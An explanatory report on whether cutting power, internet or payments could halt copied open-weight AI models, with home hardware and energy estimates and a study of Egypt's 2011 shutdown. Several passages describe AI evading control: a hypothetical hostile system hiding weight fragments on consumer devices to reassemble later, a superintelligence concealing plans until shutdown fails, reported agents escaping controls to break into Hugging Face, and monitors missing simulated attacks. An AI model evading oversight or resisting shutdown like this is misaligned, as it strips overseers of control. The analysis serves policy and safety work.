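# Electricity, Internet Connectivity and Payment Systems as Means of Stopping Decentralized AI

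## What a copied AI model needs to run and to act

Decentralized AI is artificial intelligence that many separate owners run on their own or rented machines, with no operator who can switch it off for all of them. Services such as ChatGPT, by contrast, run in data centres under one company's control, and that company can close an account or withdraw the whole product. Nobody can do this to a model that thousands of people keep on their own hard drives. Some researchers have therefore asked whether cutting off the electricity grid, the internet or the payment system, which those people still share with everybody else, would halt the AI. The answer depends on what a copied model uses each of them for.

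### Weights and permission

A trained AI model is mostly a very large file of numbers called *weights*. Training sets the weights by running the model over enormous amounts of text or images and adjusting each number to improve the results. *Inference* means using the trained model to produce output. A program loads the weights into the computer's memory and splits the user's request into *tokens*, units of text that average about three quarters of an English word. It uses the weights and the request to calculate a score for every possible next token, picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete.

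The whole calculation happens on the machine that holds the weights. It requires neither contact with the developer nor a valid subscription, so a computer can run the model without a network connection. This is called *offline inference*.

Some developers never release the file. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) gives Anthropic's Claude 4 as an example of a model that outsiders can reach only by sending requests to a server, and Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1 as examples of *open-weight* models, which anyone can download. Open-weight models often come with a licence that legally forbids certain uses, but the file runs just as well for someone who ignores the licence.

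A developer also cannot take back a model after releasing its weights. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, explains in its report on openly released weights that a developer can remove the file from a distribution site, but people who already have it can pass it on by other means. The French company Mistral AI released one of its models, Mixtral 8x7B, over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which users send pieces of a file directly to one another and no single party is in charge. Bengio and colleagues call deletion from the big hosting sites a significant barrier to casual misusers, though not to a motivated one who finds a copy elsewhere. A company can fix a flaw in a model on its own servers for everyone at once, but someone who has downloaded a copy may never install the fix.

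People who hold a copy of the model can also retrain it on new examples, which is one way to remove its safeguards, or shrink it by *quantization*, which stores each weight with fewer bits so that the model needs less memory but loses some quality. Both take far less computing power than training a model from scratch. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the international spread of risks after a release as irreversible, and therefore calls for tools that trace harmful models already in circulation. A *proliferated* model is one whose weights are on so many independent machines that no one can delete every copy.

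Most people who hold these copies have ordinary reasons. The OECD's *Balancing innovation, transparency and risk in open-weight models* mentions health care and national security, where organisations may prefer to run a model locally because they consider their data too sensitive to send to an outside company. Any measure that stopped every copy would also stop the ones these organisations use.

### Electricity, connectivity and payments

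The three shared inputs matter to different degrees at different moments in the life of a copy.

| | Electricity | Connectivity | Payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obtaining the weights | Briefly | For a download, though a hard drive passed by hand also works | Usually none |
| Running them on one's own machine | Constantly | None | The electricity bill |
| Running them on a rented machine | Constantly, at the data centre | To send work and collect results | Regular rent |
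| Acting on the world | Constantly | For anything done online | Wherever the action costs money |
| Keeping going for months | Constantly | Little, on one's own machine | Bills, repairs and any rent |

A model on its own produces only text, so it can describe a bank transfer but cannot make one. The software around the model turns its output into action. An *agent* is an AI system that acts through tools such as a browser, a command line or a payment account, and it can do only what those tools and their passwords allow. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of the ways AI might cause a catastrophe, therefore treats the whole deployment (model, tools, credentials and surroundings) as the thing to assess. It also points out that no cutoff can stop a person from reading what an unconnected model wrote and carrying it out by hand.

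Payments are the least obvious of the three needs. A model on a computer that somebody already owns hardly uses *payment rails*, the cards, banks, transfer systems and blockchains that carry money. They matter when the model's holder rents computing power or an agent has to buy something. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) lists data centres, networks, robots, factories, and power generation and distribution as what an AI system needs to survive and operate, but does not list payments. He regards all five as necessary for a system that operates worldwide, but thinks that some of them alone would be enough to keep one going locally. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) do address money, suggesting strict identity checks at cloud providers, online financial services and online job platforms so that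 an AI system out of human control could not easily gather resources or spread.

### Pausing a model and erasing it

A cutoff can do three separate things to a proliferated model. *Stopping computation* means the machine no longer runs the model. *Stopping actions* means leaving the model running but cutting the links through which it affects the world, as Salesforce's "Agent Kill Switch" does when it blocks an agent's credentials. *Stopping further copying* means keeping the weights from reaching new machines. One measure rarely does all three. A nationwide internet outage prevents most new downloads and most online actions, but models already on local disks can keep running. A blackout also stops computation on machines without a battery or generator, but only in the area without power.

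A blackout stops a copied model only temporarily. A computer's working memory empties when the power fails, so a half-written answer disappears, along with any part of the conversation that the software had not saved. The weights are stored on a disk, which keeps its contents without electricity. When the power returns, the owner can restart the program, which loads the same weights, and the model is as capable as before. Erasing the model would require wiping or destroying every disk that holds a copy.

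Gruetzemacher builds this point into his plan for emergencies. He separates containment, which arrests an AI system by cutting the infrastructure under it, from threat neutralization, which removes the system for good. He warns that lifting containment before neutralization is complete would bring the threat back. In his example, a hostile system hides pieces of its weights across many consumer devices, along with a small program that monitors the news for signs that the authorities are relaxing and then reassembles the model. He admits that the computing load and the delays might be excessive, and nobody has seen anything like it happen. But the warning applies even without a hostile system, because a laptop left switched off in a drawer preserves a model just as well.

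The only remedies he considers certain are leaving some or all of the cutoffs in place indefinitely and replacing the network and the computers before reconnecting anything. He thinks governments would be unlikely to do either unless the damage had already come close to threatening human survival.

### "Just pull the plug"

People who hear about dangerous AI often answer that computers can be switched off. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reported in September 2026 that President Trump had said something similar, that we "always have something to stop them".

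The argument that AI can be stopped by cutting off its power is stronger than critics sometimes admit. Every program needs hardware and electricity. Even Barnett and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers human extinction a likely result of the present course of AI development, accept that shutting down an AI system confined to data centres is relatively straightforward technically. Each copy of a model also needs its own processors, memory, energy and upkeep, so the number of copies is a poor guide to what they can do together. NTIA adds that large and heavily used models are the most likely to depend on commercial data centres. If so, a shutdown would not have to reach every laptop. Closing the data centres would leave smaller and slower models, but on this view the danger lies mostly with the large ones.

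*Can we just pull the plug?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, which accompanies a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, grants that the most powerful systems today run in corporate data centres. But it argues that a system smarter than people would hide its plans until a shutdown could no longer work. By the time the operators noticed anything, it might have code running elsewhere on the internet, shelter in a rogue state's data centres, or smaller copies of itself on stolen computers. It adds that the companies have revenue to protect and a record of explaining away warning signs.

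There is some evidence for the claim about noticing too late. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped their intended controls and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models. OpenAI claims in hindsight that the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day earlier. Anthropic tested its own monitoring ten times on each of 40 specially designed simulated attacks. According to Axios, the monitoring caught 8 of them every time and never caught half of them. The claim about a fugitive model sustaining itself on stolen machines is a forecast about systems more capable than people, and a reader who doubts that such systems are coming has no reason to accept it.

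A second reply is that an AI could be hard to switch off even if it never escaped. Second Thoughts' *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?* takes an older OpenAI model, GPT-4, and lists what an engineer would have had to switch off: ChatGPT, several separate interfaces for programmers, experimental services that perhaps nobody had catalogued, and an installation belonging to another company, Microsoft. *Un-unpluggability* is a forum post that grew out of a meeting at the British foreign ministry where officials asked whether one could simply unplug a dangerous AI. It lists six properties that make a system hard to turn off: rapid gains in power, gains or aims that people fail to perceive, redundancy, other people's dependence on the system, active defences, and the ability to replicate. The post predicts that dependence will cause trouble first, because everyone who relies on a system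 has a reason to resist its removal. Aguirre, a physicist who campaigns against building smarter-than-human AI, compares the likely difficulty with that of turning off social media.

For open-weight models, the reply no longer depends on its most contested premise, that an AI would copy itself out of its maker's reach, because the maker publishes the weights and people copy them. This doesn't show how dangerous the copies are, and here advocates of pulling the plug have a fair point. Bengio and colleagues estimated early in 2026 that the leading open-weight models trailed the leading closed ones by less than a year, so companies could still switch off most of the most capable systems. But with a gap that short, abilities that a company can switch off this year may be on private disks the next. Barnett and colleagues describe a system spread widely over personal computers as much harder to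 shut down than one in data centres, and are unsure whether shutting it down is technically feasible.

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, the disagreement over switching off AI comes down to whether three conditions hold: people can identify the dangerous activity in time, trace it to machines they can reach, and interrupt it without creating a worse hazard. A proliferated model fails the second condition almost by definition. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) uses the term "Off Switch" for the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure that would let the world halt AI on demand, and describes it as still to be built.

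### Chokepoints and their cost

Cutting shared infrastructure is an attempt to get round that second condition by denying all the machines something they use, so that the authorities don't have to find each one. This works best at a *chokepoint*, a service that many users depend on and that a few parties control and can deny to others. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that AI has several, because anyone who wants a banned model has to fetch it from a platform like Hugging Face or run it on servers from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which are subject to American law. This leaves out BitTorrent and home computers, but it is right about ordinary businesses, most of which would give up a banned model. The article concedes that facilities and customers outside the United States are the real difficulty.

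Governments and companies have long used chokepoints against targets unrelated to AI. An *internet shutdown* deliberately cuts off access for a country or region, usually on its government's orders. In *financial deplatforming*, banks, card companies or payment processors refuse to serve a person or organisation. Past uses of these measures are the best available evidence of how they would affect a proliferated model, and the cases can be compared by asking three questions about each.

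A measure can be assessed by what it stopped, how long it worked, and who else it harmed. It may have ended computation, blocked only certain actions, or only kept new copies from arriving, and it may have affected some users but not others. Assessing how long it worked includes checking whether people found a way around the cutoff before it ended, and what happened afterward. Harm to people and services that were not the target is *collateral damage*, which tends to grow with the reach of the measure. Gruetzemacher orders his five kinds of infrastructure roughly by the damage that shutting each one down would cause, from data centres (least) to power (most). He expects an emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure, including power, to harm billions of people through the loss of medical care, food and water, and would reserve it for a moment when humanity was about to lose control altogether.

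## An open-weight model on a home computer with no connection

A model running offline on a home computer needs only electricity to keep running. How much a power cutoff could achieve depends on how long the computer can run without the grid and how useful a model that fits on it can be.

Qwen 3.8 27B is a good example. The Chinese company Alibaba released it on 14 August 2026 under a licence that lets anyone use and copy it. The "27B" stands for 27 billion parameters, or weights. Willison (2026), a programmer who tests new models on his own hardware, tried it two days after the release in *Qwen 3.8 27B is excellent, but it defaults to wildly overthinking things*. He used a MacBook Pro laptop with 128 GB of memory and a DGX Spark, a small desktop computer that the chip maker Nvidia sells for AI work.

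### Which models fit at home

A computer runs a model at a useful speed only if the weights fit in its memory. The space they need follows from a short formula:

**memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per weight ÷ 8**

Developers usually publish weights at 16 bits each. At that size, a model with 27 billion parameters takes 54 GB of memory, more than most home computers have. Quantization to 4 bits cuts this to 13.5 GB, but a model with a trillion parameters still needs 500 GB at 4 bits.

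The formula gives a minimum, and real files are somewhat larger. The compressed file Willison used takes up 17 GB, or about 5 bits per weight, because the usual "4-bit" formats keep some of the weights at higher precision. The program also needs working space. ApX's hardware guide *Qwen 3.8 27B* adds 2 GB for a cache of intermediate results covering 8,000 tokens of conversation and 2.5 GB for the software.

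The cache grows with the length of the text. At ApX's rate, the cache alone would need 64 GB for the longest conversation the model can handle, about 262,000 tokens. That estimate is probably too high, because according to Qwen, the Alibaba team behind the model, only one in four of the model's layers uses the kind of attention that stores results for every token. This would reduce the cache to about 16 GB. Either way, an owner with a 24 GB graphics card can load the model but can't give it very long documents.

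| Model | Parameters | Weights at 4 bits, by the formula | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 27 billion | 13.5 GB | 24 GB graphics card, or a laptop with 32 GB |
| Muse Glimmer (Meta) | 30 billion | 15 GB | The same |
| Gemma 4 31B (Google) | 31 billion | 15.5 GB | The same |
| A larger Qwen model of August 2026 | 125 billion | 62.5 GB | A desktop with 128 GB |
| GLM-5.2 | 753 billion | 377 GB | A server |
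| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.7 trillion | 850 GB | A server |
| Qwen 3.8, largest version | 2.4 trillion | 1,200 GB | A server |

Reports from users agree roughly with the table. Intelligibberish (2026), an anonymous blog, reports that Gemma 4 31B takes about 20 GB on a 24 GB card. In *166 posts tagged “local-llms”*, the running log on his blog, Willison describes an 18 GB version of Muse Glimmer and recommends a machine with at least 32 GB to leave room for other programs. The 125-billion-parameter model is an in-between case, since the two compressed versions that Willison tried on the DGX Spark took 72.5 GB and 78.9 GB. At the small end, Google's official iPhone app runs a Gemma model with a 2.5 GB download.

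Almost no home users can run the largest open-weight models of 2026 on their own computers, even though anyone may download the files. Someone who wants to run GLM-5.2 will normally have to rent a server.

### How fast they run

An ordinary model has to read all its weights from memory to produce each token, so its speed can't exceed the memory's bandwidth (the amount of data it can deliver per second) divided by the size of the weights. Apple's M4 Max chip can deliver up to 546 GB a second, which gives a ceiling of about 32 tokens a second for 17 GB of weights. Willison measured 15 to 30 tokens a second on his machines, one of which has Apple's successor to the M4. Intelligibberish reports a little over 30 for Gemma 4 31B on a desktop graphics card.

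People have found two ways round this ceiling. One is to run a *mixture-of-experts* model, which uses only a fraction of its weights for each token, so the computer has much less to read. In *Local agentic workflows are getting crazy good*, Sagrista Selles compared an ordinary model with a mixture-of-experts model on a gaming laptop whose graphics card has 16 GB of memory. Neither model fitted on the card, so part of each sat in the laptop's slower main memory. The ordinary model, with 27 billion parameters, ran at 4.5 tokens a second, which he calls "borderline unusable". The mixture-of-experts model, with 35 billion parameters of which only 3 billion are active for any one token, ran at 35 to 40.

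The other way is to have a process that uses less compute predict several tokens ahead, then have the full model check the predictions together. Willison found that this made Qwen 3.8 27B run about 72% faster on the DGX Spark than in his first setup.

Twenty tokens a second is about fifteen words, faster than most people read. But recent models write out their reasoning at length before they answer, and the user has to wait for it. At the model's default setting, Willison's request for a drawing of a pelican on a bicycle took 21 minutes and produced 22,276 tokens of reasoning and 3,223 tokens of drawing. With reasoning switched off, the same request took just over two minutes and the drawing was worse. Pedal Assist Coding, a blog about programming with AI, reports that some work on a desktop Mac took 15 to 20 times as long as it would with Claude Sonnet, a model that Anthropic hosts.

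Georgi Gerganov, who created llama.cpp, a widely used program for running models locally, wrote in a comment that Willison reposted that he had used the previous Qwen 27B model almost daily for six weeks. He ran it on a Mac or on a desktop with an Nvidia RTX 5090 graphics card, for "small mundane tasks" on his own software project.

### Energy per token

The energy that a token costs is the power the computer draws divided by its speed:

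**joules per token = watts ÷ tokens per second**

A laptop that draws 60 watts and generates 20 tokens a second uses 3 joules per token, or 0.83 kilowatt-hours per million tokens. A fully charged 100 watt-hour battery, about the largest that laptops have, would run it for 100 minutes, enough to generate about 120,000 tokens.

The speed in this example was measured, but the 60 watts is an assumption, since Willison gives no power figures. *Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025), a large study of local models, provides a check. It measured how much power each machine's AI chip drew while answering questions, and published accuracy divided by power. Dividing its accuracy figures by that ratio gives an average power of about 170 watts for a desktop Mac with the M4 Max chip, running a much bigger model than Qwen 3.8 27B, and about 290 watts for an older Nvidia card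 with 24 GB of memory. The Mac figure has a wide margin of error and is probably somewhat high for a laptop. The table shows how much the choice of power figure matters.

| Computer | Power | Tokens per second | Joules per token | kWh per million tokens | Tokens from 100 Wh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop, fast end of Willison's range | 60 W (assumed) | 30 | 2 | 0.56 | 180,000 |
| Laptop, middle of the range | 60 W (assumed) | 20 | 3 | 0.83 | 120,000 |
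| Laptop drawing as much as the desktop Mac | 170 W | 20 | 8.5 | 2.4 | 42,000 |
| Desktop with a 24 GB card | 290 W (card only) | 30 | 9.7 | 2.7 | 37,000 |

The last row is only a rough guide because it combines a power figure for one card with a speed that Intelligibberish reported without naming the card.

At 3 joules a token, one battery charge would generate about a hundred thousand tokens, enough plain text to fill a novel. Reasoning uses tokens quickly, so the same charge would produce fewer than five of Willison's pelican drawings made with careful reasoning, or about thirty quick ones.

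Long tasks use even more energy. In *Qwen3.8 27B*, Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently, reports that the model took about 28 minutes per task on a set of demanding professional, coding and science problems. It ran on Alibaba's own servers at about 64 tokens a second, so it produced roughly 110,000 tokens per task. On a laptop at 20 tokens a second, the same task would take an hour and a half and use about 92 watt-hours, nearly the whole battery. This excludes the energy used to read the input, which was about 77 times as long as the output for these tasks, although software can reuse much of that work from one step to the next. During a blackout, a laptop without another source of power can answer questions for a while but can complete only about one long agent task.

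### Running on sunlight

Solar panels remove the time limit. *Offline intelligence*, a blog post by mdh, who worries about losing access to AI, lists the parts: panels, a battery, a charge controller that keeps the battery from overcharging, and an inverter that turns the stored power into the kind a wall socket supplies. Owners of off-grid cabins and boats have used the same equipment for decades.

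The post gives no output figures, but they can be estimated. If a 400-watt panel gets the equivalent of four hours of full sun a day and the equipment loses a quarter of the energy, 1,200 watt-hours a day are left. That would run a 60-watt laptop for 20 hours and produce about 1.4 million tokens, enough for about thirteen of the long tasks above. In a northern winter, with the equivalent of perhaps one hour of full sun a day, the same panel would run the laptop for five hours and yield about 360,000 tokens. A desktop drawing 400 watts in total could run for three hours a day in good weather and less than one in winter.

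Running the computer through the night also takes a battery of around 1.2 kilowatt-hours, equal to about a dozen laptop batteries. These figures are for a system built to run without the grid, whereas ordinary rooftop panels often switch off when the grid does.

### How many questions a home computer can answer

Whether this matters depends on how useful the tokens are. The most thorough evidence comes from Saad-Falcon and colleagues at Stanford University and the company Together AI. They gave about a million questions to more than 20 models that use at most 20 billion parameters per token, and ran the models on eight kinds of chip, from one in an Apple desktop to data-centre processors. Half the questions were prompts that people had typed into ChatGPT. Most of the rest were reasoning problems in subjects such as mathematics and physics, and the remainder came from two smaller sets of difficult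 exam questions.

They marked the problems against known answers. For the chat prompts, another AI model judged whether the local answer was at least as good as one from Qwen3-235B, a much larger open-weight model. They then divided each model's accuracy by the power it drew to get the measure in their title.

The study's headline figure is 88.7%, the share of questions that at least one local model got right. This is an upper limit, because a user would have to know in advance which model to ask. The best single model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, answered 71.3% correctly, but it needs a machine with a lot of memory. Qwen3-14B, which would fit on an ordinary gaming card, answered 60.0%, and the 4-billion-parameter version answered 49.6%. The best local model of 2023 answered 23.2%.

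Accuracy per watt rose by a factor of 5.3 from 2023 to 2025. Better models account for a factor of 3.1 and better chips for 1.7. Data-centre chips were still at least 1.4 times as efficient as local chips on the same models.

These results come with two caveats for a person cut off from the internet. First, almost all the questions were single exchanges of one prompt and one reply. Saad-Falcon and colleagues say that a smaller test on multi-step tasks showed the same general pattern, but the 88.7% applies only to single exchanges, and an agent that must take fifty correct steps in a row has fifty chances to go wrong. Second, the researchers recommend combining local and cloud computing. In their simulation, small models on a home-class chip handled 80.7% of the questions and a large model in a data centre handled the rest, but a person offline could not reach that larger model.

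Local models handled chat prompts much better than technical ones. The best single model handled 88.9% of the ChatGPT prompts but 64.9% of the reasoning problems, and even with a free choice among all the local models, coverage fell to about 60% in fields such as architecture and engineering. A cutoff that left only home computers running would therefore barely affect someone who wanted help with a letter, but would affect an engineer much more.

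### What the owner loses offline

mdh describes the solar-powered computer as a machine "that holds all of human knowledge". Tests of recall do not support this. A 17 GB file can't store everything in the text that went into its training, and small models forget more than large ones.

*AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a test of this ability. It consists of factual questions across many fields. Right answers raise a model's score, wrong answers lower it, and the model may decline to answer. Artificial Analysis, which runs the test, found that Qwen 3.8 27B answered only 17.3% of the questions correctly. When it didn't answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer instead of declining about 29% of the time. Its predecessors guessed more. In April 2026, Qwen 3.5 27B scored −42 and Gemma 4 31B scored −45, against −10 for comparable versions of GPT-5, according to an Artificial Analysis comparison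 relayed in BestHub's *Open-Source Small LLMs Reach GPT‑5‑Level Intelligence*. A negative score means more wrong answers than right ones.

A connected model can make up for much of its missing knowledge by searching the web. Sagrista Selles finds that models of this size lack the broad knowledge of the largest ones but "get very close" with the right tools. Web search is the most useful of those tools, and an internet shutdown removes it. A user who prepares can store an encyclopedia and reference books on the same disk for the software to search, which helps with settled facts but not with news or anything the user didn't save.

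Tools that run on the computer itself keep working without a connection. Willison asked models to add two numbers of up to 13 digits and give the result in words. With reasoning switched off, Qwen 3.8 27B got 24% of about 5,000 sums right. With reasoning on, it got 167 out of 169 right, because it worked through the columns one at a time. A local calculator program would do the sums faster, using almost no energy.

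The same applies to a lot of programming. Willison's laptop was offline when Qwen 3.8 27B built him a working web page for drawing labelled boxes on photographs, from a single request. The model added a drawn scene for testing because, according to its reasoning, the page could not depend on outside images. With reasoning off, it produced a page that put the boxes in the wrong places. An offline programmer would still be without the online libraries of ready-made code that most software relies on.

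An owner without a connection also can't download newer models, and this matters within months. Qwen 3.6 27B came out in April 2026 and Qwen 3.8 27B in August. Qubrid, a company that rents out computing power, noted that the newer model scored 52 and the older one 38 on the version of Artificial Analysis' overall index in use that summer. An owner who lost the connection in July would have missed that gain. By December, Artificial Analysis had marked Qwen 3.8 27B as outdated and was recommending a newer Qwen model in its place.

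During an outage, the owner also loses access to models running on bigger computers, whatever files are saved on the laptop. Qwen plans a hosted version of the same 27-billion-parameter model with built-in tools and room for a million tokens of text, about four times the default. Willison sent his pelican request to the 2.4-trillion-parameter version through an online service and received an animated drawing.

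### How far home computers trail the best models

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in August 2025 that the best models able to run on a single top gaming card, then selling for under $2,500, matched the best models overall from 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model released at the end of July 2025 scored 53 on Artificial Analysis' index of the time. OpenAI's o1, the leader just under eight months earlier, in December 2024, had scored 52. Epoch cautions that developers of small models are more likely to tune them to particular tests, so the lag in everyday use may be somewhat longer.

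A more recent figure from Epoch AI, which counts open-weight models of any size, is an average lag of four months behind the best closed models since January 2026. Most of the leading open-weight models are too large for a home computer, so the home user's lag is longer.

It is hard to tell from the 2026 results how much longer. Qwen reports that Qwen 3.8 27B scored 73.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of tasks done by typing commands into a computer. Claude Opus 4.6, a leading model of February 2026, scored 78.2%. The small model is further behind on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, with 30.8% against 40.0%. It scored higher on SWE-bench Pro, a coding test, with 61.7% against 53.4%, but this comparison is unfair to Opus because Qwen tested its own models on a corrected version of the questions and used Anthropic's older published score for Opus. If these results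 hold up, the lag is a little over six months, at the short end of Epoch's range.

An independent score from the same month was even better. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, noted that the model was only one point behind GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which have about 28 and 63 times as many parameters.

Artificial Analysis then replaced the tests in its index. The new version includes longer professional and scientific tasks, and the same model scores 20 on it. The model got 79.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 in the company's own run and 5.6% on the much harder version 4.1. These lower scores don't measure the lag by themselves, since harder tests lower the best models' scores too, and 20 is still well above the median of 11 for open-weight models of similar size. But a model that scores close to the leaders on a test most good models pass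 can fall behind them on a harder one. The long tasks in the new index are also closer than the Stanford study's chat prompts to what people fear from autonomous agents.

The best models meanwhile keep improving. By November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) listed Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at the top of its capability index, and reported that neither met its standard for an employee when Epoch gave them real work from its own office. A model that trails these by most of a year is a capable assistant but a poor substitute for a skilled person on a long job. However, home computers may not stay harmless, because in a year or so a gaming card will probably be able to run models as capable as today's best.

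Nobody can say with much confidence how many home computers run open-weight models. Websites count downloads, but one download can supply several machines, and many people download a model and never use it. Computers that run a model offline send no data that could be used to count them.

### Cutting off the home computer

An internet shutdown, such as those Iran's government has imposed since 2019, would stop this computer's searches, updates and online actions, but the model would still run. Neighbours could also keep copying the model, since its 17 GB fits on a cheap memory stick. The whole country would have to stay offline for months before the model's age became a serious drawback.

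A payment blockade would be even less effective, because the model costs so little to run. At 20 cents a kilowatt-hour, a million tokens cost the owner about 17 cents in electricity. Alibaba charges $3 for a million tokens of output from the same model on its servers.

A power cut would stop most desktops immediately, but a laptop would run the model for about 100 minutes continuously, or last a day or more if its owner asked only a few short questions and otherwise left it asleep. With a solar panel and a battery, it could continue indefinitely on a few hours of sunlight a day.

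The authorities would also have trouble cutting power only to the people running models. A laptop drawing 60 watts uses as much electricity as an incandescent light bulb, and a gaming desktop running a model looks on the meter much like one running a game. To stop them, a grid operator would have to black out whole neighbourhoods. Other residents would lose refrigeration, while owners of solar panels could keep running models.

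## Egypt's internet shutdown of 2011

Shortly after midnight on 28 January 2011, Egypt's government cut the country off from the internet in an attempt to put down mass protests against President Hosni Mubarak. The shutdown lasted five and a half days. In *Egypt Leaves the Internet*, Cowie (2011), a co-founder of Renesys, a company that tracked the paths internet traffic takes, called it unprecedented in the history of the internet. Researchers abroad recorded the cutoff almost minute by minute, so their records show quite precisely how much such an order stops.

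### The order

The protests began on 25 January. Within a day there were reports that Twitter was unreachable, though an official denied that the government was blocking any social network. The general cutoff followed two days later.

The shutdown's legal basis was Article 67 of Egypt's 2003 telecommunications law. According to a summary published by the Global Network Initiative (2017), a group of technology companies and human rights organisations, the article gives the telecommunications regulator direct control of every provider when national security is at stake. The regulator, working with the armed forces, can then make the providers carry out its plan. Article 68 entitles the providers to compensation (ICT Policy Africa, *Egypt Telecommunication Regulation Law*, 2003).

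After Mubarak fell, the new cabinet confirmed that his government had used this law, according to Egypt Independent's *Telecommunication regulation changes in the works following revolution service blackout*. The head of the regulator thought the power would probably survive because governments need it in wartime. Four years later, the rights groups AFTE and ARTICLE 19 (2015) were still calling for an urgent review of the law.

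The government needed very few companies to comply. Cowie names four internet providers whose customers lost their connections: Link Egypt, Vodafone/Raya, Telecom Egypt and Etisalat Misr. The state owned the largest provider and needed only a few phone calls to get the others to comply, according to OpenNet Initiative's *Egypt Turns Off the Internet. Now What Happens?* (2011). The government also told mobile phone companies to suspend service in selected areas. In a statement carried by Converge Digest's *Vodafone Restores Cell Phone Service in Egypt* (2011), Vodafone said it had no legal or practical way to refuse. It added that the authorities could have closed its network themselves, and that service would then have taken much longer to restore.

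### How a country withdraws its routes

The internet consists of tens of thousands of separate networks, each run by a company, university or government. Every network holds blocks of numerical addresses, and every device that other computers can reach directly has one. The machines that forward data from one network to another (*routers*) need a record of which neighbour leads towards each block of addresses.

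Routers share this information using the Border Gateway Protocol, or BGP. A network announces to its neighbours that it can deliver data to a certain block, they pass the announcement on, and within minutes routers all over the world have a path to it. The network can cancel the announcement by sending a message called a *route withdrawal*. Once no path is left, routers elsewhere discard data addressed to that block. Nobody outside can then reach the computers there, even though the computers and cables still work.

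A provider can disconnect its customers by changing settings on its own routers, without sending anyone to cut a cable. The government disconnected its own population, but Cowie observed that the fibre-optic lines carrying traffic between Europe and Asia through Egypt seemed unaffected.

### Twenty minutes

Dainotti, Squarcella and colleagues, in *Analysis of Country-wide Internet Outages Caused by Censorship*, reconstructed the shutdown from public archives of BGP messages. The archives showed 2,928 Egyptian address blocks at 10 p.m. Cairo time on 27 January. The rest of the timeline follows, also in Cairo time.

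| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 January, 22:24 | The first 15 blocks disappear; 236 are gone by about midnight |
| 28 January, from 00:12 | Roughly 2,500 more disappear within 20 minutes |
| 28 January, 01:30 | 176 blocks remain visible |
| 31 January, 22:46 | One surviving provider loses all 83 of its blocks |
| 2 February, 11:29 | The first blocks return |
| 2 February, 11:56 | More than 2,500 are back |

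Cowie counted about 3,500 withdrawn routes, and RIPE NCC's *Analysis of Egyptian Internet outage 27th January* tracked 3,089 address blocks belonging to 51 networks. The totals differ because each team chose its own list of Egyptian addresses, but both place the collapse in the same short period.

The shutdown was fast because of how Egypt was connected. Dainotti and colleagues explain that most, if not all, of its undersea cable links led to one building, the Ramses Exchange, which was also the main connection point of the state's own telecoms company. In CircleID's *Egyptian Government Shuts Down Most Internet and Cell Services* (2011), Craig Labovitz of the network security company Arbor Networks also points to the small number of cables, and to companies' dependence on strict government licences. The handful of providers and the single exchange formed what discussions of AI call a chokepoint.

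The surviving provider was Noor Group, whose customers included the Egyptian stock exchange. Cowie wondered whether the government had left it connected so that the markets could open the following week, but nobody established the reason. *Connectivity status for Egypt* (O'Brien, 2011), a post to a mailing list of network engineers, reported that when Noor went down on 31 January, its support staff told customers the cause was "technical problems" that would take a few hours to fix.

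### What kept running

Dainotti and colleagues could also observe machines inside Egypt. The University of California San Diego monitors a huge block of internet addresses that almost nobody uses. Most of the data arriving there comes from infected computers looking for others to infect, so it shows which parts of the world can still send data.

Traffic from Egypt dropped sharply during the shutdown, but some continued. Much of the remaining traffic appeared to come from Conficker, a worm that infects Windows computers and then scans addresses at random. A few Egyptian address blocks were still visible, and some networks whose routes were gone could apparently still send data. No replies could reach those networks, but the worm didn't need replies to keep scanning.

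On 31 January, a botnet, a set of infected computers that take orders from a remote controller, began a coordinated scan from thousands of machines around the world. Its Egyptian machines seem to have missed the order, because they joined in only after the connection returned on 2 February. The shutdown paused software that waited for instructions from abroad but did not stop software that already had them.

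### The $90 million estimate

The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, estimated the direct cost at no less than $90 million in *The economic impact of shutting down Internet and mobile phone services in Egypt* (2011), published two days after service returned. Taylor Reynolds, one of the two economists who made the estimate, explained the method in a panel discussion, transcribed in the Brookings Institution's *From Arab Spring to Cheating Students in India* (2016). The team already had data from the Egyptian government because he had been about to fly to Egypt to finish a review of its telecoms industry. They estimated that telecoms companies would lose $18 million in revenue a day and multiplied that by five.

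The OECD's note adds that this daily sum corresponds "on a yearly scale" to 3–4% of the country's economic output. That percentage describes a shutdown lasting a full year, which would cost about $6.6 billion at $18 million a day. On that basis, the $90 million estimated for the five days is roughly a twentieth of one percent of annual output. The estimate also seems to be based on the whole industry earning nothing for five days, even though mobile calls resumed on the second day and landlines never stopped, so it may be too high as a measure of telecoms losses.

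The estimate almost certainly understates the total cost, since it leaves out every other industry. The OECD mentions tourism, online trade and call centres for foreign customers. The call centre companies had earned $1 billion in 2010, or around $3 million per working day. The shutdown affected Vodafone's customers in New Zealand, because Egyptian call centres handled about a third of the company's customer service there. The OECD expected lasting damage if foreign companies stopped trusting Egypt's networks, but warned that it would be very hard to separate this damage from the effects of the revolution.

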